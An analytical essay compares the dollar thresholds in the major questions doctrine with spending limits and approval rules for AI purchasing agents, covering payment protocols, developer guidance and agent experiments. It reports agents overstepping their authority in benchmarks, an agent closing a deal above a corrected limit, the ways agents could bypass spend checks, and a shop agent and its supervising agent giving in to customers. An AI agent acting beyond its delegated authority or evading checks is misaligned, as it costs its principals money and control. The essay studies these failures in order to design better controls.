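- She turns the Court's statement that the eviction ban covered 80 percent of the country into nearly 240 million people affected. That share of the population was about 265 million, and most of them were neither landlords nor tenants behind on rent.
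- Her table suggests that 20 million student borrowers were eligible for relief. About 43 million were, and 20 million of them would have had their whole debt cancelled.

Lam concludes that courts should look at the scale of the industry, the number of people affected and the wider consequences in each case, rather than adopt a fixed monetary line such as the $200 million then in force. She would prefer that Congress write explicit thresholds into its statutes, as it has done with percentage caps on tariffs. The number would then be chosen by Congress, whose intentions the doctrine is meant to protect.

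She also raises the possibility of a "major calculations" doctrine, for cases in which an agency transforms a result by changing a method or definition. An agency that alters one input in a formula can bring thousands more firms under a rule without explicitly claiming any new power. Her point is a good one, because a court that looks only for large new claims of authority could miss such a change.

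### "Billions of dollars"

Jonas focuses mainly on political significance, which he wants judges to measure with evidence such as bills introduced, polls and search data. He treats economic significance as nearly solved, writing that it "can be boiled down to the dollar amount" of an action's expected impact and that the Court has largely settled on billions of dollars. He relies mainly on *King*, though, like Gorsuch, he misreads the tax credits in that case as private spending.

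His other evidence is weaker than it looks. He lists *Biden v. Missouri*, on vaccination of health workers, as a case in which a majority invoked the doctrine. But the page he cites is from Justice Thomas's dissent, and the majority did not discuss whether the question was major. He also says that billions of dollars were at stake in *MCI*, the 1994 telephone case, but Justice Scalia measured the change at issue by the 40 percent of customers it affected.

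Jonas repeats, without comment, a Texas judge's statement that the student loan plan's $400 billion was "20 times more" than the sum in the eviction case. That sum was $46.5 billion of rental aid, so the plan was less than nine times as large. A threshold based on earlier cases depends on judges reporting the sums in those cases correctly, which this judge did not do.

Jonas also gives a counterexample to his own threshold, a hypothetical Food and Drug Administration ban on energy drinks under an ambiguous statute. The ban would involve billions of dollars and anger many people, but he doubts that its significance would be "vast".

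### The sums side by side

The table puts the main Supreme Court cases on one scale by dividing each dollar amount by GDP in the year of the decision. GDP rose from about $10.6 trillion in 2001 to about $31 trillion in 2026. The *American Trucking* share uses EPA's estimate, converted from 1990 to 2001 prices. *Ohio v. EPA* is a 2024 case about a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines.

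| Case | Sum | What it measures | One-off or annual | Source of the sum | Share of GDP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Trucking*, 2001 | $46.6 billion, 1990 prices | Compliance cost | Annual | EPA | 0.6% | Doctrine not used; EPA won |
| *Gonzales*, 2006 | None | None | None | None | None | Important question; government lost |
| *Utility Air*, 2014 | $22.5 billion | Administrative cost | Annual | EPA | 0.13% | Doctrine used; EPA lost on these permits |
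| *King*, 2015 | "Billions", perhaps $20 billion | Transfer | Annual | No source cited; rough estimate | 0.1% | Major question; agency won |
| Eviction ban, 2021 | $46.5 billion | Proxy figure (rental aid) | One-off | Congress | 0.2% | Doctrine used; agency lost |
| *NFIB v. OSHA*, 2022 | $2.98 billion | Compliance cost | Six months | OSHA | 0.01% | Doctrine used; agency lost |
| *Biden v. Missouri*, 2022 | $1.38 billion | Compliance cost | First year | The health agency | 0.005% | Doctrine not used; agency won |
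| *West Virginia*, 2022 | $1 trillion or more, 2009 prices | Lost output | Total to 2040 | Energy Information Administration | Under 0.2% of output over the period | Doctrine used; EPA lost |
| *Nebraska*, 2023 | $430 billion | Loan principal cancelled | One-off | Congressional Budget Office | 1.6% | Doctrine used; agency lost |
| *Ohio v. EPA*, 2024 | Hundreds of millions, "if not billions" | Compliance cost | During the lawsuit | Repeated in the opinion | 0.003% at $1 billion | Doctrine not used; plan blocked on another ground |
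| *Learning Resources*, 2026 | $4 trillion | Transfer (deficit reduction) | Total, probably ten years | Government's brief | About 1.3% a year | Doctrine used by three justices; President lost |

One-off sums look larger than annual sums as shares of GDP because the whole amount falls in one year. Spread over thirty years at a 3 percent discount rate, the student debt comes to about 0.08 percent of GDP a year, less than the permits in *Utility Air*. Thirty years of full compliance with the air standards in *American Trucking* would cost about $900 billion in present value at 1990 prices, more than twice the student debt even before adjusting for inflation.

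The row for *West Virginia* could also be different. By EPA's own estimate, the Clean Power Plan would have cost $5 billion to $8 billion a year, or 0.02 to 0.03 percent of GDP.

### Testing the claim

Jonas's threshold fits every case in which a majority used the doctrine and money was prominent, but this is weak support because nearly everything in the table meets the threshold. A line of one billion dollars a year would be ten times the line for a major rule. If "billions" includes totals over several decades, however, the threshold covers nearly every major rule, and the Court plainly does not think it hears 50 to 100 extraordinary cases a year.

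Cases in which large sums did not trigger the doctrine are the useful test. The largest is *American Trucking*, where the annual sum at stake, as a share of GDP, was over fifty times that of the OSHA vaccination rule. But the doctrine was young in 2001, and a defender of Jonas could say that EPA's air quality standards were economically significant and that the agency had the clear authorization it needed.

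*Biden v. Missouri* is harder to explain that way, since the doctrine was well established by 2022 and the dissenters relied on it. But the majority said nothing about significance, so it is unclear whether they thought the question minor or thought the statute so clear that its significance did not matter.

*Ohio v. EPA* raises the same difficulty. *Major Floodgates*, by Jacobi and Monast, reports that opponents of the ozone plan had argued in the D.C. Circuit that it was a major question. The Supreme Court cited possible costs in the billions when it blocked the plan, but only as harm the challengers would suffer during the lawsuit. It ruled against EPA because it found that the agency had probably failed to explain whether its calculations still worked after many states dropped out.

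*Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case on greenhouse gases from cars, is another counterexample, though it has no dollar figure. EPA did not want the power to regulate these gases and argued that doing so would have greater economic and political repercussions than regulating tobacco. The Court still held that EPA had the power. The Court distinguished the tobacco case because nobody was proposing a ban and because EPA had no comparable history of denying its authority.

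Raising the cut-off does not help. Jacobi and Monast observe that the economic impacts in the Court's cases have "generally been $50 billion or higher", but add that the Court has never adopted such a cut-off. They base the range on the eviction, student loan and power plant cases, so its lower end is the rental aid figure, which was only a proxy. A $50 billion cut-off would also leave out the OSHA rule, as well as *King* unless one added up several years of tax credits.

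A threshold set as a share of GDP would keep pace with the economy, but it would not sort the cases either. Any annual share low enough to include the OSHA rule also includes *American Trucking*. A share high enough to exclude *American Trucking* leaves only the tariffs and the student loans, and it leaves the student loans only if the court counts their full cost in a single year.

### One wage rule, two prices

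Lower courts have had to apply the doctrine without a number, and they have reached opposite answers about the same rule. In November 2021 the Department of Labor raised the minimum wage that federal contractors must pay. Jacobi and Monast report that the department put the economic impact at $1.7 billion. A federal court in Arizona held that this fell well short of the sums in the Supreme Court's cases. A court in Colorado called it "a small economic impact" that would not measurably affect GDP, and the regional appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, affirmed in April 2024.

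A federal court in Texas disagreed. It relied on uncertainties that public comments had raised, multiplied the impact by ten to $17 billion, and held that the rule was economically significant. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in February 2025.

If the department's $1.7 billion was an annual figure, as such estimates usually are, the ten-year total would also be $17 billion before discounting. Judges who agreed on the facts could then reach figures that differ by a factor of ten because they chose different periods. The Supreme Court has never said which period to use.

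The Tenth Circuit noticed another choice, whether to count the cost of the whole rule or only of the part in dispute. The companies before it ran outdoor recreation businesses on federal land and argued that the department had no power over firms with permits of that kind. Yet they measured the question by the cost of the whole rule, which covered all contractors. The judges remarked that the narrower question would clearly not be one of vast significance, but they accepted the companies' framing because the government had not contested it.

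Other litigants have also pointed to costs beyond their own dispute. Jacobi and Monast describe a company that disputed less than $3 million in cleanup costs at one polluted site but argued that the national cost of cleaning up such sites made its case major. A defendant sued over one text message cited the size of possible class actions, but the court rejected the argument. The Fifth Circuit did apply the doctrine to a licence for a single nuclear waste storage facility in Texas, but the Supreme Court reversed in 2025 because the challengers had not been proper parties to the licensing proceeding.

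The size of an industry has not persuaded judges when the case concerned only a few firms. In 2024 a New York court refused to apply the doctrine in the Securities and Exchange Commission's suit against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, because the industry could not compare with those in the Supreme Court's cases. Defendants in similar suits valued the global market at over $1 trillion. That figure is what people would pay for the assets, which is a poor measure of what the Commission's enforcement would cost.

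### The critics

Critics disagree about whether better measurement could fix these problems. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Major Questions About the Major Questions Doctrine*, written before *West Virginia*, assumed that the threshold must lie above $100 million a year but found no way to tell how far above. It noted that even $1 billion a year is only 0.005 percent of GDP, or about $3 a person. It also asked whether to consider the total cost, job losses, or how evenly the cost falls. A $1 billion cost that would be barely noticeable if spread across the country could close every business in one small industry.

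In a 2017 article that Jonas quotes, Lisa Heinzerling denied that the test is objective, because deciding that an issue is economically and politically significant "involves subjective judgments". Even with a dollar figure, someone has to judge whether $22.5 billion is a lot, and the answer depends on what one compares it with.

Natasha Brunstein and Richard Revesz, whose 2022 article Jonas discusses at length, mostly criticized measures of political salience. They noted that a statute can be uncontroversial when Congress passes it and divisive by the time an agency uses it, and that opponents of a rule could pay for a campaign to make it look important. They also found that the Trump administration used broad measures of significance to attack its predecessor's rules and narrow ones to defend its own. Cost estimates are harder to manufacture than public anger, but they too depend on when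 they are made. The Clean Power Plan looked expensive in 2015, but the market had met its target by 2019.

Gorsuch bases the doctrine on the rule that Congress makes the laws. *The Major Questions Doctrine* argues that if agencies may not legislate, that should hold for small questions as well as large ones, so the principle doesn't explain why the doctrine applies only above some level of importance. The article also observes that Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Brown & Williamson* did not single out the tobacco industry's economic importance from her other arguments.

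A Fifth Circuit judge made a simpler version of this argument in a 2015 dissent about an immigration programme with up to 4.3 million beneficiaries. She wrote that whether an agency has broken its statute does not depend on whether its action affects one person or millions.

### The best reply

Justice Barrett responds that nobody should apply the test the critics attack. She treats cost as evidence of what Congress probably meant, not as a trigger for the doctrine, so it needs no threshold. A large sum makes it less likely that Congress granted a power in passing, a long history of modest use makes it less likely still, and a judge considers them together. Courts use similar open standards elsewhere, such as when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care.

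This answers the complaint that cost alone cannot sort the cases, since Barrett agrees. It is less useful to an agency that wants to know in advance whether its rule is safe. Jacobi and Monast quote a survey of lower court decisions, which found that many judges seem to treat the doctrine as "a grab bag of factors" and choose among them. An open standard works for drivers because juries and judges have applied it to thousands of similar accidents, but the Supreme Court has decided only about a dozen major questions cases, on subjects as different as cigarettes and evictions.

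Jonas's better reply on this point is that numbers can contradict a judge's instincts. In 2018 the government banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Guns are among the most divisive subjects in American politics, so common sense suggests that the ban was a major question. But there were at most 520,000 of the devices in a country with over 400 million guns, only nine bills in Congress had mentioned them in six years, and 83 percent of people in one poll supported a ban. Jonas therefore ranks the ban's significance as low. His measures are crude, but a judge who had to write them down would find it harder to confuse a small question with the large subject it belongs to.

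Jonas also points to an example in Breyer's 1986 article that courts have ignored. Breyer thought the question of whether newspaper sellers in Los Angeles were employees under labour law was minor, and the question of whether foremen nationwide were employees was major. As Jonas reads him, Breyer judged each question by its importance within labour relations, without asking how important labour relations were to the nation.

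Applying Breyer's approach to money means comparing a sum with the programme it changes. The student loan plan would have cancelled about 27 percent of all federal student debt, and the government's cost of running the two permit programmes in *Utility Air* would have risen about 300-fold. The contractor wage rule's $1.7 billion was about 0.3 percent of the more than $600 billion the government spends on contracts each year. The vaccination rule for health workers cost about 0.1 percent of what Medicare and Medicaid spend. Unlike the totals, these ratios separate the cases in which judges found a major question from those in which most did not.

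The ratio works only when there is an existing programme to compare with. Neither the eviction ban nor the OSHA rule had one of the same kind, so a judge would have to treat each as wholly new, and by that measure even a cheap new programme would look enormous. The ratio also does not show whether the statute grants the power, and EPA won *American Trucking* because the statute did.

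## Spending limits for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Courts have never settled on a sum that makes a question major, but companies routinely set sums above which their staff need approval. A clerk may place small orders alone, a manager must sign for larger ones, and the largest need a second signature. An order above the limit may be sensible, but someone else has to review it first. The $100 million threshold for federal rules works similarly, triggering extra analysis without forbidding the rule. Businesses that let AI agents buy things have copied this arrangement, and payment companies are building it into payment systems.

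### From company policy to software

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on repairing the written instructions that agents follow, gives the example of a company that sends any contract for professional services above $25,000 to its procurement office. The office requires a legal review, confirmation that there is money in the budget, and either three quotes or a reason for using a single supplier. The limit was $50,000 until October 2024, and the company's procedure for paying suppliers, last edited in January 2024, still gave the old figure. An agent that followed the procedure would put through a $40,000 consulting contract without any of those checks.

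Designers of agent payment systems usually combine several limits. A cap on each payment limits the damage from one mistake, and a daily or monthly cap limits the total loss from many payments. A list of approved suppliers, sometimes with a cap for each, restricts whom the agent can pay. A person must approve any payment above a set amount, and a second person must also approve payments above a higher amount.

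*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. It runs eight checks on each action, three of which concern amounts: the size of the payment, the remaining budget and the minimum balance. The others cover the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of operation, and whether the agent has paid this recipient before. If an action fails any check, the owner must approve it on their own device. Raising a spending limit requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint.

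Wang hypothesizes that the checks will automatically block at least 90 percent of unauthorized transactions while stopping or referring at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. These figures are targets for future tests, so they don't yet show whether such limits catch the right actions. The design also assumes that the agent can reach the software that signs payments only through the checks. If the agent can sign payments directly, it can bypass the limits.

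### One payment, step by step

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system they describe. In the example, an imaginary customer, Acme Corp, lets its finance director, Jane, approve supplier payments of up to $100,000 each. She delegates a much smaller power to a procurement agent.

| Payment | Who decides |
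|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to an approved cloud supplier, within a total of $25,000 a month | The agent alone |
| Any other supplier payment up to $25,000 | Jane |
| More than $25,000, up to $100,000 | Jane and a second approver |

The $25,000 figure is a monthly total for the agent but the size of a single payment for Jane. Over a year the agent could spend $300,000 without asking anyone, three times the largest payment Jane can approve.

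Suppose an established supplier sends an invoice for $3,800. The payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a record of the payment with the payee, the destination account, the amount and other details. The software turns the record into a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters any of those details.
2. A rules engine checks the payment against the agent's limits, the supplier list and the current state of Jane's delegation. Acme's own settings turn the results into a decision, which here is to allow the payment.
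3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the monthly total.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The software that connects to the bank recomputes the digest, uses up the credential and sends the money.

The agent never gets unrestricted access to the bank account. It can propose any payment, but ordinary code decides whether the payment goes ahead.

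The ledger matters when an agent does several things at once. In the example, two proposals for $4,000 arrive at the same moment when only $5,000 of the month's total is left. If both read the balance before either spends it, both will appear to fit. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of trade between companies' agents, keeps track of three quantities to deal with this problem: the budget B, the amount already committed C, and the amount reserved for pending deals R. A new payment of p fits only if

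C + R + p ≤ B.

Acme's agent has committed $20,000 of its $25,000 limit. The first proposal brings the total to $24,000, so the ledger reserves the money. The ledger rejects the second because it would bring the total to $28,000.

Later the agent prepares a payment of $50,000 to a new supplier. It cannot make this payment itself but may send the proposal to Jane and the second approver. Both must approve the same digest, so if someone changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved, her approval no longer applies. Their approval covers only this payment, and the agent's own limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000.

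In this design, the amount is one of several reasons a payment may need a person's approval. A payment also needs approval if it goes to a new supplier or a changed account, or if it cannot be reversed, so an invoice for $500 could need approval while one for $4,900 goes through without it. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot stop an authorized person from approving a fraudulent invoice. They report no test of how often this happens.

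### A limit that changed during the negotiation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, uses a hypothetical server purchase to show how a correctly written spending limit can fail. A company authorizes its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 and sends it to negotiate with sellers' agents in an online marketplace. The negotiation takes several days because of server maintenance problems.

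Partway through the task, the person in charge realizes that they meant to authorize $10,000 and corrects the figure in the company's access management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above $10,000, and the seller is entitled to think that the buyer meant it. The company can no longer undo the purchase by itself, and its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

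The company had the right limit in its records, so choosing a better one would not have helped. The agent needed to check the limit again before it agreed. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation just before the final commitment, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period. They also recommend human review of purchases above a set value, though this would slow purchases somewhat.

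In Blackburn and colleagues' system the payment would probably have failed, because the rules engine checks the current delegation when the agent pays. But the system accepts a slightly out-of-date record for low-risk payments, so a limit lowered minutes earlier might not be applied. A check at payment may also come too late, since the agent had already made its promise to the seller. *From Conversations to Commitments* addresses this problem in its example of an airline that books hotel rooms. The hotel's system verifies the evidence of the buyer's authority before it allocates any rooms, so an offer without valid authority never becomes a booking.

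### What the user approves in the payment schemes

In consumer payments, a shop that receives an order from a stranger's AI agent needs to know that the person authorized it, and for how much. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of both. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. The Paypers reported that Google wanted to keep AP2 independent of any one platform and open to more of the industry.

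AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the shop verifies it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the firm that holds the user's card details verifies it, sometimes along with the card network. If the user is present, they see the finished order and its price and approve both.

If the user will be away, they approve conditions instead. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, which the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. No language model controls the confirmation screen, so the agent cannot approve its own request.

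The user has now signed an "open" mandate, which sets the budget. In AP2 this mandate can also limit which cards or other payment methods the agent may use. When the tickets go on sale, the shop produces a signed order for, say, $940. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for $940, tied to that order, and presents both mandates. The record therefore contains the ceiling the user approved as well as the price, which only the agent approved.

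At $1,010 the payment would fail, because the verifying firms must check the conditions with ordinary code, which cannot assess whether the seats are worth another $10. A condition such as "near the main stage" is harder to check with code. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new kind of condition to define exactly how to evaluate it. A shop that is unsure it can meet the request may bring the user back to confirm. The budget is probably the condition the system can enforce most reliably.

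AP2 is also designed to prevent an agent from using one permission twice. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A short expiry would have helped the server buyer, since a $20,000 mandate that lasted one day could not have supported a deal several days later.

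The other large schemes cover different parts of the problem:

- OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In that version the user confirms a particular order in the chat, and OpenAI gives the payment processor an allowance that names the shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic. It establishes who is buying, and Visa deals with the amount separately, through spending limits that cardholders set for their agents.
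- Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which is also donating it to the FIDO Alliance. Google calls it a tamper-proof log of the actions that users have authorized, and it works with AP2.

Merchants will probably have to support several of these schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Consumer products already include spending caps. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried Google's announcement that its Gemini assistant would start paying bills and completing purchases for users, subject to such caps.

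### What developers tell their models

A spending cap in a payment system works even if the agent's model makes a mistake. Developers also try to teach the model when to ask, which matters for actions that don't go through a payment system, such as a promise to a supplier.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Since September 2025, OpenAI has told them to work independently for long periods only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers the goals the model may pursue, the tools it may use, the side effects the user accepts, and the points at which it must stop for approval. OpenAI gives spending money as an example of a side effect. The scope must also have an end, after which the model stops unless the user renews it. OpenAI separately tells its models to keep side effects small, particularly irreversible ones.

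Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude, its family of models, in January 2026. The constitution says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and it asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work or making choices that are easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. If another agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, it says, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information.

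Neither document sets a dollar amount above which a model must ask. A sum that is trivial for an airline could be a month's rent for a student, and the developer does not know which one is using the model. Both companies leave the number to deployers and users. If they set none, the model has to judge from context, much like the babysitter with the credit card in Justice Barrett's hypothetical.

### How agents handle money

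A spending limit can also change how an agent bargains. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and gave the buyers different budgets. Buyers with low budgets tended to win larger price reductions. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget.

A user who sets a generous cap to avoid interruptions could therefore pay more for the same goods, even if every purchase stayed within the limit. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain harder. One remedy that doesn't depend on the model is to keep the cap in the payment system and give the agent a lower target price. Some agents in the experiment also kept negotiating long after they should have given up, which wastes time and computing power that a spending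 limit does not cover.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares agents that negotiate alone with agents that can consult their user. In one game, the agent negotiates for a used road bike listed at $800. The buyer has a budget of $720 but can stretch to $750, and gets nothing if the talks fail. In one version the agent knows these figures, and in the other only the user knows them and the agent must ask for guidance before it commits. People often have two limits like these, a sum they would like to stay under and a higher one they would accept, but most payment caps record only one.

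In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over a messaging service, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Employees talked it into discounts, and it ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15 online. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid.

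A purchase cap might have limited the order of metal cubes, but it would not have prevented the discounts or the missed sale, because neither required a payment from the shop's account. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, now several generations old, so the losses are a poor guide to what current models would earn.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and the shop did better. Anthropic credited part of the improvement to a new requirement that the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added a second agent, in the role of chief executive, to rule on requests to give customers lenient terms. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but the second agent approved about eight times as many of these requests as it refused. Both agents ran on similar models and were inclined to please the customer, so the second was a weaker check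 than the human approver who must agree to Acme's payments above $25,000.

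## Testing monetary scales for an agent's sign-off

Payment systems can enforce almost any spending limit, but the people who deploy an agent still have to choose the amount and decide what counts toward it. The Supreme Court faced both choices in the major questions cases and settled neither. A firm setting a limit for its agent can still learn from how the dollar figures in those cases were misleading.

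### The rule borrowed from the doctrine

*Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Robe, 2026) states that an agency claiming power to make "major policy decisions" must point to clear congressional authorization. Under an equivalent rule, an AI agent needs sign-off only when an action is large and the instruction does not clearly cover it. A small purchase under a vague instruction can go ahead, and so can a large payment that the principal plainly ordered. If a company's owner writes "pay this $30,000 invoice today", the order is the sign-off, and asking for approval would only make the owner repeat it.

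The law of private agents already covers unclear instructions. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) quotes the 1958 Restatement of Agency, a summary of American case law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The paper turns this into a standard for AI agents. An action usually rests on assumptions, such as that the user has only one reservation to cancel. The agent may act if, for each assumption, it has checked the facts, the user has settled the point or approved the action anyway, or it tells the user while the action can still be undone. The standard does not depend on the dollar amount, but its last option is useful for purchases, because telling the user about a refundable order causes less delay than waiting for permission.

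Other writers have come close to this parallel. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rewrites judges' interpretive canons as strategies for reading an AI system's principles. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent's authority is nearly always open to interpretation, as when a user tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats the example of an agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake that buys a ticket to Japan. No published work appears to apply the major questions doctrine to an agent's sign-off. The test, the worked example of a firm and the lessons below are therefore original analysis, and nobody has tried them on real purchases.

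### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act, and with probability p its principal does not want the action. If the agent takes an unwanted action, the principal loses L dollars. Asking for sign-off costs c dollars, which covers the time to read and answer the request and any harm from the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the principal pays c and stops the action when it is unwanted. The agent should therefore ask when

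p × L > c, or equivalently L > c / p.

With a 1 percent chance that the action is unwanted and a $10 cost of asking, the threshold is $1,000. At that level, a hundred requests cost $1,000 and on average prevent one loss of $1,000, so the firm breaks even. The table shows how the threshold changes with both inputs.

| Cost of asking | 0.1% chance unwanted | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
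| $1 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $2 |
| $10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $20 |
| $100 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $200 |

The same $1,000 limit suits a reliable agent whose principal can answer with one tap and an unreliable agent whose principal has to hold a meeting to answer. People who disagree about a limit can use the formula to tell whether they disagree about the agent's reliability or about how much of the principal's time each question takes.

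The probability is harder to estimate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) cites a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs. At those rates and a $10 cost of asking, the threshold would be only $38 to $95. But the benchmark's tasks come from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, so they are much harder than reordering paper. A firm could get a better estimate from its own records, by counting the orders it later cancelled or returned.

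The loss from an unwanted purchase also differs from its price. If the seller will take back a $1,000 item for a 15 percent fee, the loss is $150, and the agent could spend about $6,700 on such items before it was worth asking. A contract with an early-exit penalty can cost more than its first year's price.

The formula multiplies two factors, L and p, which correspond to the doctrine's two steps. A large action has a large L, and a clear instruction lowers p. If an agent may risk a $1,000 loss without asking only when p is below 1 percent, it may risk a $10,000 loss only when p is below 0.1 percent. This is a numerical version of Lord Camden's maxim, which Justice Gorsuch quoted in the tariff case, that larger powers need clearer law.

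Taken literally, the formula would also require the agent to query the $30,000 invoice unless the chance of a mistake was below 1 in 3,000. A plain order may not be that safe, since someone could have forged the message or changed the account number. But the formula assumes that asking corrects the mistake, and the owner who gave the order would probably just confirm it. Software that compares the payee and account with earlier records would catch more of these errors at almost no cost.

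Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reach a similar rule by a different route. They write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c is the cost of reviewing one, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, the same quantity as p × L. The term β measures how fast errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise, which is the threshold above. If errors spread, the best share can lie in between, at a = (c − h) / (2βh). With β at 1.5 and h at 30 percent of the review cost, the agent should take 78 percent of its actions alone. With h at 80 percent, it should take only 8 percent alone. A firm should therefore review a sample of actions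 that fall below its threshold. Darapaneni and colleagues add that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the percentages.

### Four scales and one invented firm

Fernhill is an imaginary firm that rents coffee machines to 2,000 offices. Its procurement agent has a budget of $40,000 a month and a standing instruction to keep the firm stocked and its supplier accounts in order. A request to the manager costs about $10. Fernhill could measure the size of an action on any of four scales:

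- On a fixed sum, the agent asks before any payment above $1,000.
- On a share of the budget, it asks when purchases from one supplier in a month pass 5 percent of the monthly budget, or $2,000.
- On a multiple of precedent, it asks when a payment is more than twice the largest one the manager has approved for that kind of purchase.
- On total cost, it asks when everyone affected would together bear more than $1,000 over the life of the decision.

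The agent then faces six actions.

The first is an $1,800 invoice for coffee beans, the same as last month's, under a contract the manager signed. The agent should pay it. The second is a series of forty $150 orders for spare parts, from one supplier in one month. Earlier parts orders were also about $150, but $6,000 of parts is far more than Fernhill needs, so the agent should ask before placing that many.

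A monitoring service then offers a subscription at $90 a month, which renews every year unless someone cancels during one week in January. Over five years it would cost $5,400. The manager has approved similar services at $60 a month, but the agent should ask about this one because it could run for years. The agent also finds a free setting in the courier's portal that would bill Fernhill's customers for delivery. Each customer would pay $3 more a month, or $6,000 in all, so the agent should ask about that too.

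The fifth action is to permanently delete five years of warranty correspondence to free up storage. Nobody has put a price on the letters, but the agent should ask, since Fernhill may need them to claim repairs. In the last action, the owner orders the agent to pay a named dealer $30,000 for a van. The agent should pay because the order is clear, even though the largest previous equipment payment was $9,000.

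| Action | Right response | Fixed sum | Share of budget | Multiple of precedent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean invoice, $1,800 | Act | Miss | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Forty parts orders, $6,000 | Ask | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Renewing contract, $5,400 | Ask | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Free setting, $6,000 to customers | Ask | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Permanent deletion, no price | Ask | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
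| Van, $30,000, plainly ordered | Act | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Hits out of six | | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scales are better than these scores suggest, because the six actions are hard cases. All four would catch an unrequested $25,000 order for new machines, the kind of mistake most firms set limits to prevent.

A limit set as a share of the budget catches the parts orders at the fourteenth, when the total reaches $2,100. It works because it adds up a month's purchases, so a fixed limit of $2,000 per supplier per month would work equally well. Unlike a fixed limit, a percentage also adjusts when the firm grows or shrinks.

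A total-cost test flags the courier setting only if the software counts losses without subtracting gains. Fernhill would save exactly what its customers paid, so the money is a transfer, like the tax credits in *King v. Burwell*, and the net cost is zero.

The scales do better if the agent first checks for clear authorization. The owner's order covers the van, and the signed contract covers the beans. The fixed sum and the multiple then get two cases right each, the share of the budget gets three, and total cost gets four. An agent that asks when either the share or the total exceeds its threshold gets five right and fails only on the deletion.

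Current models also seem to give the most weight to the user's instruction. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature. When the user had not requested the action, every model became less likely to take it, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Raising the stakes lowered the rate by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because some pairs differed in more than the intended feature and the human labels came from three computer science students.

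No monetary scale works for the deletion, because it has no price to compare with a limit. Fernhill could use a proxy figure, such as the $12 a month it pays for storage, but that would be as poor a guide to the records' value as rental aid was to landlords' losses. The formula can be used without a price. If there is a 10 percent chance that the manager wants to keep the letters, a $10 question is worthwhile for any loss above $100, so the agent only has to judge whether the loss could plausibly be that large.

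Reversibility is easier to judge. In Pochampally's example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of that request, but deleting it permanently is much more questionable. In the tests, making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 points.

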